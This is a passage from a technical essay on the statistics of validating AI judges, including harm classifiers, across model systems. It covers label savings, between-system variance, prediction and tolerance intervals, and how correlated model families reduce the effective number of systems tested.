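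Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between models before sharing calibration. This check would have detected the problem in biology. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but shared calibration still produced a significant advantage for Qwen when the models were practically equal. The check would also miss cases like the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, where J is the same on both systems but sharing calibration would turn a true difference of zero into one of 23 percentage points. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration, and also asks researchers to report sensitivity and specificity for each model.

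This small study compares only two models on whether their answers are correct, and it doesn't show how often shared calibration would fail for harm judges. The judge was also unusually poor at biology. A harm judge with a J of 0.85 would multiply errors by only about 1.2. But even without amplification, a judge that treats two models differently can reverse a close comparison.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

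If each new model needs its own labels, a judge is useful only to the extent that it reduces the number needed. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on this reduction for yes-or-no verdicts. The limit applies when researchers label a random sample of the model's outputs and want an unbiased estimate of its score without modelling how the judge's errors depend on the prompt. Under these conditions, no method can reduce the number of labels by more than a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. PPI++ reaches this limit if the judge scores enough outputs.

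They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's rate of agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score. Such a judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed, even if it scores unlimited outputs. On an exam, the condition roughly means that the judge is no better at the questions than the model, which is likely when an older model judges a new frontier model.

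Dorner and colleagues' framework includes safety benchmarks, where a model's score is its share of safe responses. A program that labeled every response safe would be correct exactly as often as the responses were safe, so here the limit of one half applies to any judge that is no more accurate than that program. A judge can easily meet this condition when harm is rare. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is about 95% accurate, below the 99% of a program that flags nothing. PPI++ would then need 870 labels to match 1,000 labels used without the judge.

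The judge in the earlier example is more accurate than such a program on both models, so this limit doesn't apply. Larger reductions are therefore possible, but not guaranteed. The judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 2.3 for model A but only 1.5 for model B.

Dorner and colleagues found that even the best possible savings were usually modest. On MMLU, only leading models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B could save more than half the labels. GPT-4 as a judge could never do so on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers rated by experts. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings somewhat. Savings could be larger for frontier models if judging is much easier than the task, or if developers have enough data to train a specialized judge. The first condition could plausibly hold for many harm judges, since recognizing instructions for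 a crime may be easier than writing them.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the Rogan–Gladen correction. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the same number of human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot votes was accurate enough to beat human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark of chatbot answers. The comparison assumes that people label new outputs for every model. Reusing old labels would save far more labelling, but researchers would still need to label some of a new model's outputs to check that the judge's error rates carry over.

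## How many systems does the statistics require?

Prediction-powered inference requires human labels from every model that the judge scores. A researcher who has none from a new model must infer the judge's accuracy on it from other systems, and the number of those systems limits the precision of the inference. If a judge's accuracy typically varies by about six percentage points between systems, a sample of ten systems predicts its accuracy on the next one almost as precisely as a sample of a thousand would. Guarantees that rest on weaker assumptions need more systems, such as 19 or 59.

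### Why extra labels can't replace extra systems

Let μ be a judge's average accuracy over all systems of the relevant kind, and let u be the amount by which its true accuracy on one system differs from that average. The between-system variance, τ², is the variance of u. Researchers can't observe the true accuracy directly. They estimate it from n labelled outputs, so the estimate contains a further error, e, which depends on the outputs that people happened to label:

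measured accuracy on a system = μ + u + e.

Averaging n independent verdicts divides their variance by n. If a single right-or-wrong verdict has variance σ² within a system, e therefore has variance σ²/n. Averaging over K independent systems then divides both parts by K:

variance of the average accuracy = τ²/K + σ²/(Kn).

More labels per system shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited labels, the variance can't fall below τ²/K.

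In the earlier example, a judge is right on 85% of 2,000 outputs. A verdict that is right with probability p has variance p(1 − p). If τ is 0.06, averaging this variance over systems gives a σ² of about 0.124. The table shows the resulting standard error of the average (the square root of its variance) for several designs.

| Systems × labels per system | τ²/K | σ²/(Kn) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
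| 4 × 500 | 0.00090 | 0.00006 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 5,000 | 0.00090 | 0.00001 | 0.030 |
| 20 × 100 | 0.00018 | 0.00006 | 0.016 |
| 2,000 × 1 | 0.000002 | 0.00006 | 0.008 |

Spreading the original 2,000 labels over 20 systems instead of four would halve the standard error. Labelling another 18,000 outputs from the same four systems would barely change it. A researcher who treated the 2,000 labels as independent would report a standard error of 0.008, which is correct only if every output comes from a different system. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would require more than 36 systems, however many labelled outputs each one contributed.

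### What 2,000 labels are worth

Survey statisticians express this loss of precision as a design effect, the true variance divided by the variance that the same number of independent labels would give. With equal numbers of labels per system,

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where ρ = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's success on two outputs from the same system. It is only 0.028 in the example, but with 500 outputs per system the design effect is 15.1. The 2,000 labels therefore estimate the judge's average accuracy about as precisely as 133 labels from 133 different systems. Even unlimited labels from the four systems would be equivalent to only 142 labels from different systems. With 20 systems and 100 labels from each, the design effect falls to 3.8, and the 2,000 labels are equivalent to 527.

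The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so with four systems, treating labels as independent makes it too small by a factor of 3.9. A similar problem arises when researchers ask a model the same question many times. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites evidence that accounting for this repetition can more than triple the standard error.

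In speech research, the groups are speakers. In *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) warn that confidence intervals come out too narrow if researchers ignore the similarity between recordings of one person. They recommend the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data at random, and advise adapting it to such groups. For a judge's test, this means redrawing whole systems instead of single outputs. But the bootstrap can't make up for a shortage of systems. Four systems allow only 35 different redrawn samples, and the resulting standard error is about 13% too small on average.

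### How large is τ?

The value of 0.06 is an assumption, because published tests of harm judges rarely report τ. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a 13-point gap between the *HarmBench* classifier's accuracies on two models, which implies a τ of about 0.09, or 0.08 after subtracting the likely label noise. But two models, picked as an illustration, are far too few to estimate a variance. The study labelled at least 785 outputs from each of its four models, which is enough to describe those models in detail, but four models is still a small sample for estimating τ.

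Evidence from other fields suggests that τ is often well above zero. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models as answer keys for one another on exam-style questions. Each model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from its own family, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The paper therefore recommends calibrating error rates separately for each pair of model and judge.

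The expected deviations that von Däniken and colleagues calculated for the translation metric XCOMET, described earlier, give a direct estimate of τ. The standard deviation of these values across the 15 systems is 0.77 points, about a sixth of the gap between the best and worst systems' human averages. This figure includes some sampling noise, so the true τ is somewhat smaller.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured a quantity closely related to τ for language models that judge general quality. Nine judges scored answers from 42 or more systems on a scale from 0 to 5, and Anand split the variation in scores into components. The system-by-judge component measures how much a judge's leniency, relative to the other judges, depends on the system. Adding judges reduces this component's contribution to the error in a system's average score, but adding questions does not. On MT-Bench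 with its own scoring instructions, for example, a single judge could not reach a reliability of 0.80 with any number of questions.

Anand's figures imply a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.39 points (3% to 8% of the scale) for this component, depending on the questions. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, which probably raised the estimate. But the component measures how much the judges disagree with each other, not with people, so it leaves out any error that all the judges share.

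The figure also depends on how researchers use a judge. When four judges instead compared each answer with one from GPT-4o-mini, in both orders, the corresponding standard deviation was about three percentage points of win rate. A system's win rate was on average 8.6 points higher when its answer came first, and this advantage varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Always showing the new system's answer first would help some systems much more than others.

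A labelled set can supply its own estimate of τ, but the estimate is imprecise if the set covers only a few systems. If the judge's accuracy on four systems has a standard deviation of 0.06, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.03 to 0.22, assuming a normal distribution. With 20 systems, it runs from 0.05 to 0.09. More labels don't help much with this either. Anand had tens of thousands of scores, yet the margin of error on the variance between systems' true quality was larger than the estimate itself.

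### Forecasting accuracy on one new system

If the judge's accuracies on different systems roughly follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for a new one is

average accuracy ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K),

where s is the standard deviation of the K measured accuracies and t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 represents the new system's own departure from the average, and the 1/K represents the error in estimating that average. The value of t allows for the error in s. The table gives the resulting multiplier of s, and the margins in percentage points if s is 0.06.

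| Systems (K) | t | Multiplier of s | Margin for a new system | Margin for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 4.97 | ±30 | ±15 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 3.56 | ±21 | ±10 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 3.04 | ±18 | ±7 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.37 | ±14 | ±4 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.14 | ±13 | ±3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.99 | ±12 | ±1 |
| No limit | 1.96 | 1.96 | ±12 | 0 |

Most of the narrowing happens by ten systems because t falls quickly at first. With three systems, s could easily be far too small by chance, so the interval must be wide to allow for this. With ten, s is much steadier and t is already close to its limit. Going from three systems to ten cuts the margin by 16 points, and adding any number beyond ten cuts it by at most two or three more.

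As the number of sampled systems grows, the margin for the average shrinks towards zero. The margin for a new system doesn't, because even a researcher who knew μ and τ exactly would not know whether that system was easy or hard for the judge. Once the sample is reasonably large, a much narrower forecast requires a judge with a smaller τ, an explanation for some of the variation, or labels for outputs from the new system itself.

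In the first section's example, a judge scored 95%, 90%, 80% and 75% on four systems, which gives a standard deviation s of 9.1 points. The prediction interval is 85% plus or minus 32 points, so it runs from 53% to above 100%.

### What medical researchers learned about these intervals

Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine several trials of one treatment in a meta-analysis, with trials in place of systems and patients in place of outputs. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, showed that the average alone can mislead. They constructed 80 trials with very different results that had exactly the same average and standard error as eight real trials with consistent results.

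They proposed a prediction interval for the true effect in a new trial:

estimated average ± t × √(estimated τ² + squared standard error of the average).

Here t has K − 2 degrees of freedom, one fewer than in the formula above. Higgins and colleagues chose this as a compromise, because researchers must estimate τ² from noisy estimates of the true effects. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the choice as ad hoc. The choice matters only in small samples. In the running example with four systems, the interval is about ±29 points, compared with ±22 from the simpler formula once s includes label noise. With 20 systems and 500 labels from each, both formulas give about ±13.

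*Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* uses the same interval to predict how well a statistical model will perform in a new study, which is very similar to predicting how accurate a judge will be on a new system.

The two kinds of interval can be very different. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine. On average, the drug reduced scores on a 60-point depression scale by 3.57 points more than a placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.17 to 4.97. But one prediction interval for a similar new trial ran from a reduction of 8.1 points to an increase of 0.94, so the drug might not help in every population.

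Mátrai and colleagues also found that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true effects only on average over many repetitions of the whole process. In one simulation with five studies, the best method's average coverage was close to 95%, but about 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects and a few covered only 20% to 60%. A researcher has just one interval and can't tell which kind it is. Most individual intervals came close to 95% coverage only when there were around 100 studies.

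Label noise can also distort the estimate of τ², which is usually calculated by subtracting the variance expected from noise from the observed variance. When noise is large, the result is often zero. In a simulation with 30 studies and modest differences between them, this produced a cluster of intervals that covered only about 40% of the true effects. The formula based on s avoids the problem because s still contains the noise, but its interval is wider than necessary.

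Noise of this size is likely in studies of sensitivity. If each system contributes 50 harmful outputs and the judge catches about three quarters of them, chance alone gives its measured sensitivities a standard deviation of about six percentage points. A judge with the same true sensitivity on every system would seem to have a τ of 0.06.

### When accuracies don't follow a normal curve

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the normal distribution is a poor fit for a judge that is nearly perfect on most systems. With four systems and an s of 0.06, the formula gives an interval of 64% to 106% for a judge with an average of 85%. One remedy is to calculate the interval for the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong verdicts, and then convert the ends back to percentages. The interval becomes roughly 52% to 97%, or 67% to 94% with 20 systems. The lower limits are lower than the original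 formula's because an interval calculated in log-odds extends further below a high average than above it.

Moderate departures from normality may do little harm. In simulations by Mátrai and colleagues, average coverage was nearly the same for skewed or two-peaked distributions as for normal ones. But four or even ten systems are too few to reveal the distribution's shape, and a judge might work well on most systems and fail completely on a few.

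Higgins and colleagues call intervals impractically wide if they rely on the standard deviation but assume nothing about the distribution's shape. They point out that, by Chebyshev's inequality, at least 95% of true values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean for any distribution. With a τ of 0.06, this means ±27 points, even if the researcher knows μ and τ exactly.

### Counting systems without assuming a curve

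Another approach uses only the order of the accuracies. Suppose a researcher knows the judge's true accuracy on each of K systems and wants to know whether the judge will be less accurate on a new system than on any of them. If the new system is exchangeable with the others, each of the K + 1 systems is equally likely to be the one with the lowest accuracy, so the chance that it is the new one is 1/(K + 1), or slightly less if ties are possible.

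With four systems, the chance that a new system's accuracy falls below all of theirs is one in five. To lower that chance to 5%, the researcher needs 19 systems, since 1/(19 + 1) = 0.05. The lowest accuracy among the 19 is then a 95% lower bound for the next system. A 95% range from the lowest accuracy to the highest needs 39 systems, because the new system could fall outside at either end.

This guarantee covers the whole process of sampling 19 systems and then one more. In a particular sample, more than 5% of all systems may be worse than the worst one sampled. This happens if the 19 include, by luck, none of the 5% of systems that are hardest for the judge, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%.

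A user who wants to judge one new model may accept this risk. A benchmark's maintainers have more reason to worry, because they may apply the same judge to dozens of later models and one unlucky sample would affect all of them. They might want 95% confidence that at least 95% of systems exceed the worst one seen. For this, the probability that every sampled system comes from the top 95% must be at most 5%:

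0.95ᴷ ≤ 0.05, which requires K ≥ 59.

To be 90% confident that at least 90% of systems score above the worst one sampled, a benchmark must sample 22 systems, the smallest K for which 0.9ᴷ ≤ 0.1. Statisticians call this kind of bound a tolerance limit. The table compares the two guarantees for different numbers of systems.

| Systems (K) | Chance that the next system is worse than the worst seen | Share of all systems that exceed the worst seen, with 95% confidence |
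|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | At least 47% |
| 10 | 9% | At least 74% |
| 19 | 5% | At least 85% |
| 22 | 4% | At least 87% |
| 59 | 2% | At least 95% |

With four systems, a researcher can't even be confident that most other systems would perform better than the worst of the four. This is true whether people labelled 50 or 50,000 outputs from each.

A larger sample makes the bound more trustworthy but usually lowers it, because more systems give more chances to find a bad one. If accuracies followed a normal distribution with a mean of 85% and a τ of 0.06, the worst of 19 systems would average about 74% and the worst of 59 about 71%. Neither sample size limits how far below the bound a new system might fall.

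Assuming normality greatly reduces the number of systems needed. With an average of 85% and a sample standard deviation of 0.06, the one-sided t interval gives a 95% lower limit for the next system of 69% from four systems and 73% from ten. For the stricter claim about 95% of all systems, ten systems give a lower limit of about 68%. But a limit from ten systems relies on the normal curve to account for difficult systems that the sample doesn't contain.

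### The same limit for single outputs

When a judge gives a score rather than a verdict, a researcher may want to know how far its score for a new output could be from a human score. Conformal prediction calculates a range for this difference without assuming a particular distribution. The ordinary version treats all outputs as exchangeable, which fails when they are grouped by system, because outputs from the same system resemble each other.

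*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) adapts the method to grouped data, such as repeated measurements of patients. Its simplest solution picks one observation at random from each group. These observations are exchangeable with one from a new group, so the ordinary method works. The paper's two-sided 95% range needs at least 39 groups to be useful, the same number as above. This approach discards most of the data, and its result depends on which observations it happens to pick.

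*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses every observation but gives each group the same total weight. It reserves an equal share for the new group, as if that group's errors could be infinitely large. With four groups, the reserved share is one fifth, which is more than the 5% that a 95% range can leave out, so the range must be infinite. With 19 groups, the share falls to 5% and the range becomes finite. These counts exclude any groups the researcher uses to fit a prediction model beforehand.

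Lee, Barber and Willett also proved that, if no two groups share a score, the actual coverage of a 95% range is between 95% and 95% + 2/(K + 1). This formula doesn't include the number of observations per group. In a simulation with a target of 80%, their method covered 85.5% of new observations when it had 20 groups of two and used half the groups to fit the prediction model. With 100 groups of five, it covered 81.3%, and the ranges were 29% narrower.

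Ranges for single outputs and bounds on a judge's accuracy measure different things. A range could hold for 99% of one system's outputs and only 70% of another's and still meet its target on average. Ranges are also of little use for a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, since a range that includes both "right" and "wrong" rules out nothing. To certify such a judge, researchers need to treat its accuracy on each system as one observation, so the sample size is the number of systems.

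### How much slack do noisy labels require?

The counts of 19 and 59 assume that researchers know the judge's true accuracy on each sampled system. In practice they have only estimates, and the lowest estimate might be higher than the lowest true accuracy. They can allow for this by subtracting a margin from the lowest estimate.

The slack has to cover the error on only one system, the one where the judge is truly least accurate, because the lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for that system. Label noise therefore makes the bound fail only if that system's estimate is too high by more than the slack. If the judge's accuracy there is 75% and people labelled 500 outputs, the standard error is 1.9 points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors, or 3.2 points, leaves about a 5% risk of failure. With only 50 labels, the slack must be ten points to keep the same risk.

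This risk adds to the risk from sampling systems. Nineteen systems and a slack of 3.2 points could together fail up to 10% of the time. To keep the total at 5%, a researcher could sample 39 systems and subtract 1.96 standard errors, or 3.8 points. With 39 systems, there is a 2.5% chance that the next one is worse than all of them. The same reasoning applies to the tolerance counts.

In practice, the lowest estimate will often be too low even before slack is subtracted, because a system may rank lowest partly through bad luck. Noise makes the observed results more spread out than the true values, which is why Higgins and colleagues warn against using that spread as a forecast. In such cases, subtracting slack makes an already cautious bound more cautious. But a guarantee must also cover the cases in which noise makes the lowest estimate too high.

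More labels reduce the slack, but the chance that the next system is worse than every sampled one remains 1/(K + 1). With four systems, that chance is one in five, however precisely the benchmark measures each one.

### What the formulas assume about the next system

All of these calculations require the systems to be exchangeable, and most also require them to be independent. Higgins and colleagues describe exchangeability as a judgement that the true values will probably differ, but nobody can say beforehand which will be higher. It doesn't require researchers to pick models at random from a list. Higgins and colleagues note that medical trials aren't a random sample either, because researchers design each one in light of earlier results. Developers build models in much the same way.

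The judgement fails if the researcher knows something about a new system that predicts the judge's errors. In the results of von Däniken and colleagues, for example, XCOMET tended to overrate poor translation systems. If a researcher had tested XCOMET on only the 12 best of the 15 systems, the 95% prediction interval for its error on another system would have run from −0.82 to 0.93 points. Its errors on the three worst systems were far above that range, at 1.48, 1.63 and 2.00 points.

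Twelve systems was a respectable number, and the multiplier of s was only 2.29, but the interval failed because all 12 were better than the three it had to cover. Higgins and colleagues suggest treating systems as exchangeable only after adjusting for such known differences. Here, the researcher could model how the metric's error changes with translation quality and apply the interval to the remaining variation. This would still mean extrapolating to the three poorer systems.

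The systems in this example are probably not all independent either. Two of the three worst, NLLB-Greedy and NLLB-MBR-BLEU, are versions of the same translation model, and XCOMET overrated them by similar amounts. A researcher who sampled both would have counted two systems but learned little more than from one.

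## When do several models count as one?

If a judge's accuracy on one system is always about the same as its accuracy on another, labelling both adds little to labelling one. Most related systems fall between this extreme and independence. For example, twelve systems in three families of four may provide only about as much information as four unrelated ones, depending on how similar the judge's errors are within a family. There is plenty of evidence that models resemble one another, but very little on whether a judge makes similar errors on related models.

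### How models become related

The most closely related systems are copies of one model with different settings. For example, the 42 systems that Anand used to study judges were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Developers also release a model in several sizes and later update it, usually reusing much of the training data. Other developers may then fine-tune it, as Vicuna's developers did with Llama.

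Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can link models from rival companies. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on people's conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, so Vicuna is related to both companies' models. Even without deliberate distillation, companies collect training text from many of the same public sources, which include text written by other models.

Outsiders often can't tell that two models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 exam questions from HELM, a public leaderboard. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong option on all but about four of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Anyone who grouped models by company would count them as unrelated.

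### The effective number of systems

In the previous section, u was the amount by which a judge's true accuracy on one system differs from its average, and its variance was τ². Suppose K systems form equal families of m. Within a family, the values of u for any two systems have correlation ρ, and different families are unrelated. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Each system contributes its own variance, τ², and a covariance of ρτ² with each of its m − 1 relatives, so

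variance of the sum = K × τ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = (τ²/K) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Unrelated systems would give τ² divided by their number. The effective number of systems is the number that makes the two variances equal:

effective number = K ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

This is the design effect from the previous section, applied to systems within families instead of outputs within systems. Twelve systems in three families of four, with a ρ of 0.7, count as 12 ÷ 3.1, or about 3.9, independent systems. The table shows other ways to divide twelve systems.

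| Families | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 families of one | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 families of two | 9.2 | 7.1 | 6 |
| 4 families of three | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4 |
| 3 families of four | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3 |
| 2 families of six | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 1 family of twelve | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1 |

Adding more models from the same families soon stops helping. With three families and a ρ of 0.7, the effective number can't exceed 3 ÷ 0.7, or 4.3, however many models each family contains. Adding a single model from a fourth family to the original twelve raises the effective number from 3.9 to 4.4.

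Related models also distort the forecast for a new system. Because they score alike, the standard deviation across the twelve systems is about 10% too small. A prediction interval that treats them as unrelated is about 17% too narrow for a model from a new family. Its t value is also too small, because the variation between families is estimated from only three of them. The bound based on the worst system is affected more. If the twelve systems were unrelated, a new system would have a one in 13 chance of being worse than all of them. With three families, that chance can be as high as one in four.

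The formula assumes no correlation between families, even though all language models share many features. This assumption is reasonable if the new system also has those features, because any effect they have on the judge is then already included in the judge's average accuracy, and ρ measures only the extra resemblance within a family.

Copies of one model with different settings aren't always duplicates. On MT-Bench questions, Anand found that 56% of the variance in the systems' judged quality was between configurations of the same model. That implies a ρ of about 0.44, so the 42 systems would count as about 22 independent ones. On Arena-Hard, another set of chatbot questions, ρ was about 0.74, and they would count as about 17. These figures are for the systems' quality, though, and a judge's errors might follow a different pattern.

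### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge can make different errors on two models that behave alike. Suppose both models comply with the same harmful requests, but one answers plainly and the other adds warnings. If the warnings mislead the judge, its sensitivity will be lower on the second model. Conversely, two models that comply with different requests may both begin with an apology and mislead the judge equally often. Studies of how models resemble one another are therefore only indirect evidence about ρ.

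*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points and a shared base architecture by about eight, after adjusting for accuracy. On HELM, a shared developer raised it by only two points.

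Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, by chance they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 85% of the questions, their CAPA is 0.57. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

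Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same trend, so choosing strong models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they fail independently.

Studies differ on how much more alike models from the same family are than models from different families. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images. The average correlation in accuracy on individual questions was 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates. In that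 study, models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

Both papers calculate effective numbers, but these measure how much a group of models improves on a single answer to the same question, not how many independent systems a benchmark has sampled. The estimation study concludes that one estimate from each of 30 models is worth about 1.65 independent estimates, and Bugaud concludes that 17 models are worth about 2.9 independent voters. Most of the correlation comes from what all the models share. In a test of a judge, that shared part is included in the average being estimated. After removing it, the resemblance within families for Bugaud's models is (0.67 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53), or 0.30. If a judge's errors followed that pattern, which nobody has shown, twelve systems in three families of four would count as about 6.3 independent systems.

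### Models that write alike

Similar writing may matter more to a judge than similar mistakes on exams, because the judge reads the text. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 models. Among the 25 models in the main analysis, the average similarity in meaning between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. The paper suggests shared data sources or training on other models' text as possible causes, but does not test either.

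Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their reference point, when answers to the same request are bound to be similar. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request still had a similarity above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but nobody can tell whether it is unusual without a comparable set of human answers.

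Model families also have distinctive habits. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) tried to identify 51 models from sequences of integers that they wrote. With one sequence, a third of its errors were confusions between models from different developers, but with four or five, all of its errors were between related models from the same developer. Such habits may not affect a harm judge, but they show that related models can be hard to tell apart by their outputs alone.

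Company names are still a crude guide to how similar models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well their answers to open-ended requests compressed together, adjusting for length and the characters used. Texts that share patterns compress better together. Pairs of models with fewer shared patterns chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, even after adjustments for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest (average correlation −0.22), but the measure needs no human labels, so researchers could use it to look for related models that company names don't reveal before choosing which systems to label.

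### Does a judge make similar errors on related systems?

A second experiment by Goel and colleagues comes closer to measuring ρ. Nine language models, given no answer key, marked 39 models' written answers to exam-style questions. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though on a multiple-choice version of the questions Qwen2.5-7B was right only 41% of the time and Llama 51%.

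If a judge's errors depend on how closely a system's mistakes match its own, the judge should make similar errors on two systems with similar mistakes. This is an inference, since Goel and colleagues didn't compare judges' errors on pairs of related systems. It also applies more clearly to judging exam answers than to judging harm, as with the answer-key judges described earlier.

A model's family can affect how well a judge detects its faults, even if the judge doesn't respond to family directly. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges seemed to favour work by their own model families, but this tendency disappeared after adjusting for the type of fault. If models in a family tend to commit the same type of fault, a judge that is bad at detecting it will have low sensitivity on all of them. That raises ρ in a simple average over systems, although analysing each type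 of fault separately could remove this part of the increase.

The most direct evidence described so far is that the metric XCOMET similarly overrated two versions of the translation model NLLB. This is a single pair, and XCOMET may have overrated both versions because they translated poorly. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of ρ for a harm judge, which would require human labels for at least two systems from each of many families. RAGTruth includes two GPT models and three Llama 2 models, so it could provide an extremely rough estimate for unfaithful text.

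The value of ρ also depends on the judge. The same twelve systems might count as ten for one judge and four for another, and the count might differ between sensitivity and specificity. Until someone measures ρ, it is more cautious to count each family as one system.

Similarity between judges doesn't change how many systems the labelled set contains, but it does mean that a second judge adds less evidence than it seems to. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, with stronger correlations among accurate frontier judges.

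### Leave-one-family-out testing

With human labels for systems from several families, researchers can test directly how well results carry over to a new family. They set aside every system in one family and use the rest to choose a judge, set its cut-off and estimate its error rates. They then check those estimates against the human labels for the family they set aside, and repeat this for each family.

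Leaving out one system at a time is easier than leaving out whole families, but it understates the error for a new family because the omitted system's relatives stay in the sample. Suppose there are three families of four systems, with a ρ of 0.7 and a τ of six percentage points. The average of eleven systems predicts the judge's accuracy on the twelfth with a typical error of 5.6 points. For a system from a new family, the average of all twelve has a typical error of 6.7 points. Leaving out one family at a time gives 7.1 points, which is slightly too high because each prediction uses only two families.

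Tests on benchmark scores show a similar loss. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) used language and text-embedding models' scores on five benchmarks to predict their scores on others. In eight of 11 collections of scores, predictions were worse when whole model families were left out than when models were left out at random. In a collection of text-embedding models, the share of variance explained fell from 0.77 to 0.62. That average hid a large difference between families. Prediction largely failed for the developer Jina AI's models, where the share was only 0.32, compared with 0.87 for another family.

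Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, predicted models' scores on a science exam from their coding scores, leaving out one company at a time. The average error ranged from 6.5 points for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. Neither study tested judges, but in both the loss depended heavily on which family was missing.

Leaving out a model family is not a sound test if relatives of that family stay in the sample. Smola sorted models by name, so fine-tuned models whose names didn't reveal their family remained, and Smola warns that one result therefore understates the loss. Distillation causes the same problem. Suppose three companies train their models on answers from the same outside model. Leaving out one company's models then tests the judge only on more models trained on that source. The result may hold for the next model trained on it, but will probably be too optimistic for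 a model with different training data.

Researchers can group models by their mistakes instead of their names, but this works only partly. When Bugaud sorted the 17 models by their errors alone, the groups matched the known families with a score of 0.42, where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The mismatches could reflect hidden links between models or noise.

A judge's training data can also invalidate the test. Meta trained Llama-Guard on responses from Llama models, so removing Llama from the labelled set doesn't make Llama a new family for that judge. Researchers would need to retrain the judge without those responses, or test it on a family that wasn't used in its training.

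Even a clean test gives only one result per model family. Smola gives no margins of error for these results because the families are "few and not exchangeable".

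## Do labels from more models, or from newer ones, carry over better to the next model?

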